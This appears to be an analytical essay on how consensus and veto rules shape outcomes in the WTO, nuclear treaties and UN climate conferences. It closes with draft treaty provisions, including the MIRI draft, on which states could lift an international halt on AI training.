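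A hypothetical example shows why a small state might defend a rule that often works against it. Suppose members consider ten proposals that would bind everyone. Nine would each bring the state a gain of 1, and the tenth would bring it a loss of 12. If members passed all ten by vote, the state would lose 3 overall. Suppose that under consensus, other members would block the nine. The state would then break even if it could stop the tenth. If it had only an even chance of doing so, its expected loss would be 6, which is worse than under voting. Consensus is better for this state only if it has more than a 75% chance of stopping the tenth proposal.

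Consensus is more attractive to a small country that could not withstand pressure by itself if India or Brazil is likely to oppose the same proposals. But the country then relies on India or Brazil to share its interests, and their vetoes can also stop proposals it wants.

For example, most ACP members have joined the investment agreement, yet the group's October paper on reform treats such agreements mainly as a risk to contain. Ungphakorn writes in Trade β Blog that much of the paper could have come from India, and he finds the two positions inconsistent. They may be easier to reconcile than he suggests, because a government can want this agreement in the treaty and still fear losing its veto over the next one. The group's position may also reflect the views of its most active members, or trade ministries at home and delegations in Geneva may have different priorities. A group paper is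 therefore weak evidence of what each small member has gained from consensus.

Steinberg argued that powerful states kept consensus partly because it seldom obstructed them. If so, one would expect them to turn against it once they could no longer control the results, as the EU and the United States now appear to be doing. But New Zealand, Switzerland and Norway, which never dominated the GATT, have also put forward ideas for more flexible agreements. They may find that 166 governments with different interests cannot agree often enough.

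In either case, the rule now prevents powerful states from getting some decisions they want, which counts against the view that consensus merely disguises their dominance. But India, Brazil, Türkiye and the United States, all with economies of more than $1 trillion, did most of the known blocking in 2026. Small states benefit from some of these vetoes, but they rarely control when larger states use or drop them.

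Article X:2 also cannot stop the reformers from negotiating elsewhere. The United States has warned that trade talks will happen outside the WTO. Washington and Brussels planned a similar exit in 1991, but that plan threatened existing market access and the current warning does not. Members that sign a separate agreement today must still give other members the treatment that WTO rules require. A small state that stays out keeps its right to that treatment, but its WTO veto gives it no say over the rules in the separate agreement.

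## Nuclear treaties: extension, the test ban and fissile material

Since 1995 governments have dealt with three closely related nuclear questions under three different rules. A simple majority could extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty banning nuclear tests was negotiated in a body that works by consensus, and it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Talks on a ban on making fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs, cannot begin without consensus. Many of the same countries were involved each time, so comparing the three cases helps to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the objecting country's power.

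### Extending the NPT without a vote

The NPT took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and commits them to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X:2 required a conference after 25 years to decide, "by a majority of the Parties", whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

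In April 1995, 175 of the 178 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) met in New York to decide on its extension. Ninety votes were enough for a decision, so no state had a veto, but the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without voting. Its president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, later co-wrote an insider's account, *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005). It describes a campaign by the Western nuclear powers and Russia that began well before the conference and reached almost every country. *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) says that the United States and Russia used persuasion, pressure and at times "blackmail". Russia had less leverage, but it helped to win over former Soviet republics and Iran.

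Meanwhile, Canada collected sponsors for a text extending the treaty indefinitely and without conditions. By the third week it had at least 90, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) gives the final figure as 103 states plus eight that joined later. By signing up sponsors in public, Canada made the result of a vote fairly predictable. Eleven states led by Indonesia proposed renewable 25-year periods instead, but the Non-Aligned Movement, to which most developing countries belong, could not agree on a common position.

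Governments never settled whether a vote would be secret. The non-aligned countries wanted a secret ballot because they feared pressure, while the Western and Eastern groups wanted a roll call, which would let a powerful government check whether a weaker one had kept its word. After the decision, Malaysia's delegate said that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome. Canada's text had 111 sponsors, and even with no other votes it would have passed unless at least 22 of them, about one in five, had abandoned it. Some sponsors might have preferred a rival text by Mexico, which combined indefinite extension with disarmament measures. The Acronym Institute thinks a vote could have been "extremely messy".

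Dhanapala avoided a vote by changing what members had to agree on. His draft of 7 May said that the conference decided "by consensus" that a majority favoured indefinite extension. Some states did not want to be counted as favouring it, so he removed "by consensus". The final text says that the treaty shall continue indefinitely because a majority supports this. Opponents could accept that as a statement of fact. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* describes the result as "a consensus that a majority existed".

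On 11 May Dhanapala asked whether anyone objected, heard nothing and declared the decision adopted. Malaysia then told the meeting that the extension did not have consensus. Nigeria recorded its "inability to support" it, and Syria said it could not agree unless Israel joined the treaty. Any of them could have objected a few minutes earlier, but this would only have forced a vote they expected to lose.

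Scholars disagree about how much American power explains the result. *A subtle call to greatness* attributes it to arm-twisting and divide-and-rule tactics by the United States and several allies. Onderco, in *Networked Nonproliferation*, objects that Washington could never have coerced all its opponents. That is probably right, but under majority rule Washington needed only enough of them to reach the required 90. The explanation also has to account for South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons and whose support influenced other non-aligned countries. Onderco and Van Wyk, in *Birth of a norm champion*, argue that earlier studies overstated the role of American pressure and overlooked the debate within South Africa.

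### What the other states received

The opponents could not stop the extension, but they could deny it the appearance of general agreement. Dhanapala thought a divided vote would suggest that members lacked confidence in their treaty, so he assembled a package based largely on South African proposals. One decision strengthened the treaty's five-yearly reviews, and another set out principles and objectives for disarmament. The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom also sponsored a resolution on the Middle East, after Arab states had pressed for one that named Israel.

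The extension was legally binding, but Dhanapala called the two accompanying decisions "politically binding", which meant that nobody could enforce them or cancel the extension if the nuclear powers ignored them. Under Indonesia's proposal, members could have voted in 2020 against another 25 years. They could have threatened to do so each time the treaty came up for renewal, although many would have hesitated to carry out the threat, since the treaty also keeps their neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons.

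Some of the promises have been kept better than others. In 1995, Malaysia's delegate counted about 41,000 warheads in the five nuclear-weapon states. By January 2025, all nine nuclear-armed states together had 12,241, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) data cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

| Promise in 1995 | Position in 2026 |
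|---|---|
| A test-ban treaty by the end of 1996 | Text adopted in September 1996, but not in force |
| Immediate start and early conclusion of talks on fissile material | A few weeks of talks in 1998, no treaty |
| "Systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons | Far fewer warheads, but some arsenals are growing and the last treaty limiting American and Russian ones expired in February |
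| Work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No such zone, and Israel remains outside the NPT |
| A stronger review process | Three successive conferences without an agreed outcome |

The end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, some signed before 1995, account for much of the fall in warheads. The non-nuclear states have had less success in holding the five powers to their promises. In 2026 an early draft for the review conference said that indefinite extension did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The last draft left this out, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

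### India blocks the test ban and loses the vote

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva takes all its decisions by consensus under rule 18 of its rules of procedure. It had about 60 members in 1996 and now has 65. The conference negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. India had proposed a halt to testing in 1954 and co-sponsored the 1993 UN resolution that called for the talks, but it came to oppose the treaty's text.

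India gave three main reasons. The treaty contained no timetable for nuclear disarmament. It let the five nuclear powers keep improving their weapons in laboratories and on computers. It also made India's ratification a condition of entry into force, although India had announced in June 1996 that it would not sign. India also had an interest that it did not stress in public. It had tested only one device, in 1974, and a ban would have prevented further tests.

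On 20 August 1996 India refused to let the Conference adopt the treaty. But the text was finished, and the Conference's rules did not prevent a government from presenting it elsewhere. Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. On 10 September the Assembly adopted it in resolution 50/245 by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions (Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania). Another 19 members did not vote.

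India used its formal veto in Geneva correctly and delayed the test ban treaty by three weeks. The other states could easily bypass the veto because the five nuclear powers supported the text and needed only a body to adopt it. A General Assembly vote can open a treaty for signature, but it cannot make a state join.

### Forty-four vetoes

The treaty gave India another veto, which the Assembly could not bypass. Under Article XIV, the test ban takes effect 180 days after all the states in Annex 2 ratify it. The annex names 44 countries, including India, that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, took part in its 1996 session and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with power or research reactors. The drafters treated a reactor as a rough sign that a country might one day be able to build a bomb.

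An earlier draft relied on a list of countries that would host parts of the treaty's monitoring network. India withdrew the stations it had offered, but the reactor criterion put it back on the list. The United Kingdom, Russia and China did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test, and their insistence gave India a veto even though it had asked not to have one.

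Such a rule is very hard to satisfy. If each of the 44 states independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all of them ratifying would be 0.95<sup>44</sup>, or about 10 per cent. In practice the decisions are linked, because governments watch their rivals. Pakistan is unlikely to ratify before India, and China has had little reason to move before the United States. One important ratification could prompt others, but so far these links have mostly given each government a reason to wait.

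Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

The states that have ratified cannot drop the holdouts from the list. Article XIV lets them meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but not waive the requirement. They can amend the treaty only after it enters into force. Until then, no state can demand an on-site inspection, and the ban is not binding as treaty law, although signatories have a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

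The 1996 vote still gave the treaty wide political backing, and signatories have built most of the monitoring network and run it provisionally. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. No other country is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since the treaty opened for signature. There were more than 2,000 explosions in the half-century before.

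### Pakistan and the fissile-material talks

A ban on producing fissile material for weapons would limit how many bombs a country could ever build. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate one, leaving open whether the ban would cover material that countries already had. In May 2009 the Conference adopted a programme of work that included these negotiations. Pakistan joined the consensus, then refused to agree on the practical arrangements. In early 2010 it openly opposed starting talks under the 1995 mandate, and it has done so since.

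Pakistan's main argument is that if production stopped and existing stocks stayed outside the treaty, any Indian advantage would become permanent. Pakistan also has a smaller economy and weaker conventional forces than India, so it relies on nuclear weapons to deter an Indian attack. It therefore wants the treaty to deal with existing stocks as well. SIPRI estimates that the two arsenals were roughly equal in 2025, with about 170 warheads in Pakistan and 180 in India. Pakistan fears falling behind largely because India keeps some power reactors outside international inspection and could in principle use their plutonium for weapons.

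A decision by another consensus body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, hardened Pakistan's position. The group's members coordinate limits on nuclear exports, and they had long barred most nuclear trade with India because it was outside the NPT. In September 2008 the United States asked them to exempt India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to resist, but they gave way after intense American lobbying and a statement from India reaffirming its voluntary halt to testing. The exemption let India buy uranium abroad for its power stations and save its own for weapons. Zamir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, told the Conference in 2010 that such deals would widen the gap between the two countries. Pakistan has sought a similar exemption without success.

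Other governments have put a lot of pressure on Pakistan. In February 2011 US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton complained to the Conference that one country was abusing consensus to thwart the other 64. The United States was giving Pakistan large amounts of aid, but it also needed Pakistani roads to supply its troops in Afghanistan. China was helping Pakistan build more power reactors. Pakistan had already endured American sanctions over its nuclear programme in the 1990s, and its powerful army regards the programme as essential to national survival, so probably no aid package would have changed its position.

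Pakistan also needs only to prevent change. The Conference must adopt a new programme each year, and without one Pakistan can continue making fissile material. Unlike in 1996, other governments have no finished text to take to the General Assembly. The Assembly set up two groups of experts, which met between 2014 and 2018, but Pakistan stayed away and neither group had the power to negotiate. Governments could start talks elsewhere by majority vote, but a treaty without Pakistan would not restrict Pakistani production, and India would then be unlikely to stop its own.

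The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows how much such a majority can achieve. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it at a conference the General Assembly had convened, while the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks. Small states made the law they wanted, but it does not bind any nuclear-armed state because none has joined.

Pakistan's objection is probably convenient for several other governments. India officially supports talks on a production ban but continues to produce fissile material. China also supports talks, but unlike the other four NPT nuclear powers, it has never declared a halt to production, and its arsenal is growing. Israel has shown little enthusiasm for a treaty that would draw attention to its undeclared arsenal. As long as Pakistan objects, none of them has to choose between accepting limits and blocking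 the talks itself.

The years before 2009, when Pakistan was not the main obstacle, provide better evidence for this. China would discuss fissile material only alongside weapons in outer space, and the United States refused. In 2004 the United States said that a ban could not be effectively verified and turned against the 1995 mandate, which called for verification. These governments may have changed their minds since then, and none of them blocked the programme of May 2009. But that programme, like the launch of a trade round, committed them only to talks.

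### The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026

The NPT's review conferences may vote under their own rules but in practice seek consensus, and the last three failed to agree on a final document. In 2015 the United States, supported by the United Kingdom and Canada, rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Israel, which is not a party to the treaty, also opposed the plan. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its forces occupied. In May 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it, according to diplomats quoted anonymously in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran also wanted the text to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear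 sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the document to the meeting, so formally "no one blocked consensus". Elbahtimy, who watched the last day in New York, explains in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that tabling it would have forced either Iran or the United States, depending on the wording, to object in public. He adds that other disputes could also have prevented agreement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the five nuclear powers' resistance to discussing disarmament seriously.

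### Whose objections held

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious thing successful objectors have in common. The United States and Russia each blocked a review document alone or almost alone, and Pakistan has held up the fissile-material talks for more than 16 years. India had not yet declared itself a nuclear power in 1996, but it could build a bomb, and it has kept the test ban from taking effect for three decades. In each case, an agreement without the objector would have been worth much less to the others. Malaysia and Nigeria had no comparable leverage over the NPT. If they had rejected its extension, the treaty would still have restrained almost every state it was meant to restrain.

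A powerful patron can protect even a state that has no seat at the negotiations. Israel is not a party to the NPT and could not object in 2015, but the United States objected, in line with Israel's interests. China's support for Pakistan is less direct. It has made American pressure easier to resist, although Pakistan might well have held out without China's help. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had no patron in 2008, when they were under pressure from the United States, whose goodwill they all valued.

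Egypt shows how being listed in Annex 2 of the test ban treaty can strengthen a state's position. It has no nuclear weapons and receives about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, yet it has withheld ratification since 1996, citing Israel's refusal to join the NPT. In 1995 it objected to the NPT's extension on the same grounds but could not stop it. Annex 2 lets Egypt hold out without objecting again at every meeting. The United States has not ratified the test ban either, so it is badly placed to demand that others do.

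Iran in 2026 fits the pattern less well. It had no nuclear weapons, and no ally was prepared to fight the United States to defend it. But like Georgia and Cuba at the WTO, it faced a country that had already imposed most of its available penalties, here sanctions and air strikes. The document was also a political statement, which other governments could give up with little immediate harm. Iran's success in keeping a sentence out of it is therefore weak evidence of whether a state in its position could block a binding treaty.

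The drafters of the test ban gave a veto only to states that had nuclear capability and belonged to the Conference on Disarmament. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, then called Zaire, is on the list because it was a member and had a small research reactor in Kinshasa. It ratified in 2004, so it is not known how long it could have held out. Kazakhstan had several reactors and had been the site of more than 450 Soviet nuclear tests, but it did not join the Conference until 1999, so its ratification has never been required for the treaty to take effect.

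## Climate conferences: whose objection the chair may ignore

The test-ban treaty names the 44 states that must ratify it before it can take effect, so Egypt, which is one of them, can be sure that its refusal counts. A state that objects at a UN climate conference can't be sure of this, because the chair has several times declared a decision adopted while a delegate was objecting or trying to, and the decision has stood.

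### The voting rule that governments never adopted

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) has 198 parties, which meet every year as the Conference of the Parties (COP). The Convention required them to adopt rules of procedure at their first session. These rules "may include specified majorities" for some decisions, according to a secretariat document, UNFCCC (1997). The secretariat based its draft partly on the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, according to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision making in UN climate negotiations*. One option in draft rule 42 would have let two thirds of the parties decide by vote if all efforts at consensus had failed.

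Governments could not agree on rule 42 when they first met in Berlin in 1995. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting. Developed countries wanted decisions on finance to require a second majority, based on each party's contributions, and developing countries refused, as Espen Ronneberg, a Pacific climate adviser, recalls in Scoop's *Mixed responses to PNG’s call for voting at Cancun*. The COP therefore began to apply all the draft rules except rule 42, which UNFCCC (1996) prints in bold to set it apart. It did the same in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025).

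Consensus became the working rule because governments could not agree on another. The Convention requires them to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so a government that opposes voting can block the voting rule, much as any WTO member can block a change to Article IX.

In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed getting around this by writing a last-resort vote into the Convention itself. If consensus fails, parties can adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote, though it binds only those that ratify it. Parties have never voted on the proposal and have set it aside every year since 2018. At the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Türkiye, the Arab Group, Russia, Argentina, African countries and a group of large developing countries opposed even consultations on reforming the process, according to UA.News' *UN conference opposes new sectoral targets*.

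Papua New Guinea belongs to the ACP Group, which calls consensus non-negotiable at the WTO. Its positions on the WTO and climate conferences make sense because a small state avoids new obligations when the WTO decides nothing, whereas a deadlocked climate conference lets emissions continue and the sea keep rising.

### Seven meetings at which states objected

| UN climate meeting | Who objected | What the chair did | What followed |
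|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu, Venezuela | Did not declare consensus | The conference "took note" of the accord |
| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | Declared the agreements adopted | The agreements stood |
| Doha, 2012 | Russia, Belarus, Ukraine | Declared the decisions adopted | The decisions stood |
| Bonn, 2013 | Russia, Belarus, Ukraine | Did not declare the agenda adopted | One negotiating body did no substantive work |
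| Baku, 2024 | India, with support from several others | Declared the finance decision adopted before India spoke | The decision stood |
| Belém, 2025 | Colombia, Panama, Uruguay and others | Suspended the meeting and expressed regret | The decisions stood, but talks on them continued |
| Antalya, 2026 | EU, United Kingdom, Panama, Marshall Islands and others | Declared that there was no consensus | No overall agreement |

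Copenhagen is the best evidence that small states can stop a text that large ones want. Fewer than 30 governments drafted the Copenhagen Accord, and the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the final terms. Most delegations saw it only on the last night. Six countries rejected it, including Tuvalu, which had about 10,000 people, and the Danish prime minister, who was chairing, did not overrule them. After hours of argument the conference took note of the accord, so it never became a COP decision.

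The six objectors had stopped the accord's adoption, but they could not stop other governments from signing up to it, and about 140 had done so by the end of 2010. The United States lobbied hard for support, and leaked American cables describe how it used aid to win it, according to a *Guardian* summary reprinted in Green Left's *Bolivia right to reject Cancun climate farce*. In April 2010 Washington confirmed that it had denied climate aid to Bolivia and Ecuador, which opposed the accord. The objectors delayed the accord's provisions on emissions by one year. The Hindu's *Mix of optimism, consensus and compromise at Cancun* reports that the conference in Cancún put them into a UN framework in December 2010.

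Bolivia objected again in Cancún, this time alone. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, said the text would allow 4°C of warming, and he asked the conference president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, to have the meeting "take note" of the text, as in Copenhagen. Espinosa declared the text adopted and said the report would record his objection. "The rule of consensus does not mean unanimity," she told him, adding that it did not let one delegation impose a veto (Climate Action's *Cancun agreement is ecocide says UN ambassador*). Solón warned that "it may be Bolivia tonight, but it could be any country tomorrow", according to an account in Ecolomics International's *Cancun 2010 Analyses*.

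Bolivia was no weaker than it had been in Copenhagen a year earlier. But its allies there now accepted the text, and Mexico had involved many more governments in preparing it, so few delegations shared Bolivia's anger about the process. Delegates gave the package several standing ovations. Declaring consensus in Copenhagen would have been much riskier, because the president there faced six objectors and many resentful delegates.

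### Does consensus permit a chair to overrule one objector?

Solón argued that there is no consensus if any country explicitly objects. Todd Stern, the US envoy, replied that the climate talks had in practice worked by "general agreement rather than consensus", according to Third World Network.

Solón had the better argument about the ordinary meaning of "consensus". The WTO treaty and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea both define it as he did. Better Climate Governance's *The Meaning of Consensus within the UNFCCC Rules of Procedure* (2021) reports that UN guidance also broadly treats it as general agreement without formal objections, though no text defines it fully. Espinosa's distinction between consensus and unanimity does not answer Solón, because the two differ only in how they treat silence, and Bolivia had objected.

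Stern's argument is harder to dismiss because the parties never adopted a decision rule. Their practice has to fill the gap, and practice can change. But if general agreement is enough, some number of objections must still defeat it, and the cases do not suggest what that number is. Chairs disregarded three objectors in Doha and at least five in Belém, but six were enough to block adoption in Copenhagen. Vihma (2011), in *A climate of consensus*, wrote that Cancún had stretched the concept of consensus "more than ever before" and that the talks operated in "a legal vacuum".

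The rules of procedure can also protect a president's ruling. Draft rule 34, which the parties do apply, lets a state appeal against a ruling on a point of order, but the meeting votes at once and the ruling stands unless a majority overturns it. Bolivia would certainly have lost such a vote in Cancún. In effect, consensus exists when the president declares it and most other parties let the declaration stand.

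If a simple majority can uphold a president who ignores objections, then the president and that majority can adopt a decision, even though governments refused to accept draft rule 42, which would have required two thirds. Presidents have used this power cautiously, perhaps because they need every government's cooperation at the next session.

*Unanimity or standing aside*, a 2023 paper, finds that negotiators mostly treat consensus as unanimity and that chairs then limit the damage by improvising rulings, some of which ignore objections. This makes the process hard to predict. The paper recommends more use of "standing aside", in which a state lets a decision pass without supporting it. Many reluctant governments might welcome that option, but it would not have resolved the dispute in Cancún, because Bolivia wanted to stop the text.

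### What Russia and Bolivia did next

The 2012 conference in Doha extended the Kyoto Protocol, which limits the emissions of industrialised countries, to 2020. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine had many unused emission permits, largely because their industries had collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up. The Doha decisions restricted their sale of these permits (Carrier Management, 2013). Russia tried to object, but the conference president, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah of Qatar, declared one decision after another adopted. When Russia protested, he said the report would reflect its view. Russia complained that he had ignored it (AFP, *Russian protests block UN climate talks*, 2013).

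Six months later, governments met in Bonn for preparatory talks. The three countries asked one of the two permanent negotiating bodies, the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, to add an item on decision-making to its agenda. Other governments offered to discuss the matter under an existing item, but the three refused. The body could not adopt its agenda without consensus, so it could not start work.

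On 11 June the G-77 and China, the main group of developing countries, urged the Polish chair, Tomasz Chruszczow, to "gavel the way forward" on grounds of necessity (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 June 2013* (2013)). Al-Attiyah had done the same in Doha. Chruszczow suspended the meeting instead. Russia then argued that he had no authority to settle the agenda by gavel, and the body did no substantive work in the two-week session, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–14 June 2013* (2013).

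After Bolivia's defeat, Solón told reporters at the United Nations that lawyers were preparing to take the Cancún agreements to the International Court of Justice. Bolivia never filed a case, and it would have struggled to bring one, because the court can judge only states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

Bolivia had the same right to object as Russia, so it could have blocked an agenda too. But the implementation body deals with support for developing countries, so a block would have held up work that mattered to Bolivia and its allies. Russia received no such support and, as Climate Action Network noted in *Fossil of the Day* (2013), had not taken on a target for Kyoto's second period, so it had little to lose from a wasted session. Russia also had two partners, while Bolivia had none, so their difference in size may not be the whole explanation.

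Russia's retaliation caused disruption but did not remove the limits on permit sales. Later in 2013 the COP put decision-making on its agenda, where it has stayed. In Belém in 2025, governments reported that they still disagreed and postponed the item again. At Antalya, Russia and Belarus protested that they had been passed over for seats on the COP's Bureau, the eleven-member body that helps the host run the conference (ABC Color's *Críticas de Rusia y Bielorrusia y confusión en la presidencia* (2026)).

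### India in Baku, Colombia in Belém

Chairs can ignore objections even from a state as powerful as India. At the November 2024 conference in Baku, the proposed new goal for climate finance was at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. India considered this far too little and had told the presidency that it wanted to speak before the decision. Mukhtar Babayev, the Azerbaijani environment minister who chaired the conference, declared the goal adopted before letting India speak. India's delegate, Chandni Raina, then rejected the goal and called the proceedings stage-managed. Nigeria and others supported her, but the decision stood.

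India had more economic power in Baku than Bolivia had in Cancún, and its veto of the investment agreement has held at the WTO. The rules explain part of the difference between the two forums. Under a footnote to the WTO treaty, an objection prevents consensus, so a WTO chair cannot easily declare consensus over one. Climate conference presidents are not bound by any such text.

India may also have wanted to record its anger without destroying the deal, since a collapse would have left developing countries with no new goal. Its conduct in Belém a year later fits this reading. It spoke against reopening adopted decisions and said that earlier conferences had not reopened them "even when our own countries had concerns" (Hindustan Times' *Solidarity for fantastic effort*).

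The Belém dispute concerned two decisions that the conference's Brazilian president, André Corrêa do Lago, had declared adopted. Panama, Uruguay and other Latin American countries objected to a list of indicators for measuring adaptation to climate change. Colombia objected to a decision on the mitigation work programme, a forum on cutting emissions, because it did not mention moving away from fossil fuels. The objecting countries said they had raised points of order in time. Corrêa do Lago suspended the meeting for more than an hour while officials tried to work out whether they could legally "un-gavel" a decision, according to Devex's *The 3 big outcomes of COP30’s final plenary*.

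When he returned, he said he had not known of the points of order and regretted it. The secretariat had confirmed that the decisions stood, but he suggested further work on both subjects in June and asked for guidance on best practice. Russia, despite its own experience in Doha, told the objectors to stop "behaving like children" (The Straits Times' *Boos, blow-ups and last-minute pause as a chaotic COP30 closes out*). The Latin American countries did gain something in Antalya, where governments set up a task force to improve the indicators, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

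### Antalya: objections that shape the draft

At the Antalya conference, Ireland rejected the proposed Antalya Pact on the EU's behalf because it did not mention fossil fuels. The United Kingdom, Panama and several island states also opposed it. The conference's Turkish president, Murat Kurum, did not try to overrule anyone. Hindustan Times' *No deal* reports that he said there was "no consensus on this document", and that it became the first such overall text to fail since Copenhagen. The Marshall Islands' envoy said her country would not accept an outcome that threatened its future, but the EU's objection would probably have been enough to block the pact without hers.

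More than 130 countries had wanted the pact to repeat a 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels. Russia ruled out any mention of fossil fuels, according to *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Saudi Arabia also resisted stronger wording, though sources in the Turkish presidency said the Saudis had accepted a reference based on earlier decisions. The presidency left fossil fuels out, although it could have put the majority's wording to the meeting and declared it adopted over Russia's protest, as Al-Attiyah had done in Doha. Russia got the wording it wanted before the final meeting began, without having to object in public as Bolivia had unsuccessfully done in 2010.

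The mitigation work programme allows a closer comparison because it came up at both conferences. In Belém the decision stood although Colombia objected. In Antalya governments adopted no decision on the programme after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank, in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Colombia was alone on that point and the president says he missed its signal, so the timing of the objections and the number of countries objecting may explain part of the difference. Saudi Arabia and Russia also had an easier task because having no decision suited them, while Colombia wanted the programme to do more.

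## What draft agreements say about who may lift an AI training halt

In Antalya, Saudi Arabia and Russia had the easier task because they were content with no decision. States that wanted to keep an international halt on AI training would have the same advantage if the halt stayed in force until governments agreed to end it. If the halt expired unless governments agreed to renew it, states that wanted to resume training would have the advantage. No treaty contains either rule, because governments had not agreed to a halt by early December 2026.

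### Where governments stand

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have mostly agreed to talk. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But before the meeting Trump had told other leaders that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

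The United Nations is at an even earlier stage. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue to build agreement, Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the close of the summit, he asked them only to begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

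Anthropic, a leading American developer, voluntarily postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It can end or extend that delay without asking anyone. The safety accord that six companies signed with the White House in September is also voluntary, as the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* explains.

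### A council of two

Researchers have begun to write treaty texts. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a full draft with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) fear that AI much more capable than people at every mental task would lead to human extinction. They want to stop progress towards it until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

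The draft limits the computation that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs.

| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about a week's work for 16 Nvidia H100 chips | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
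| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions |

The upper limit is low, at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. For models that already exist, the draft forbids further training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would run the system. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could also veto the technical body's decisions. Other states could join the Council later only if both founding members agreed.

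Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", because no halt could work without the two countries where most frontier AI development happens. They expect these two to draw or pressure nearly all other states into joining. They also limit the number of governments that must agree to a change, to keep the treaty easy to adjust in a fast-moving field.

### What the two vetoes can stop

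The draft offers three legal ways to loosen the halt. The Council can amend the treaty, the technical body can raise the limit, or it can exempt types of training that the Director-General considers safe, such as training for medical technology. The United States and China can each block all three, so neither can legally lift the halt if the other objects. No other party has a vote, even if all of them want the halt to continue.

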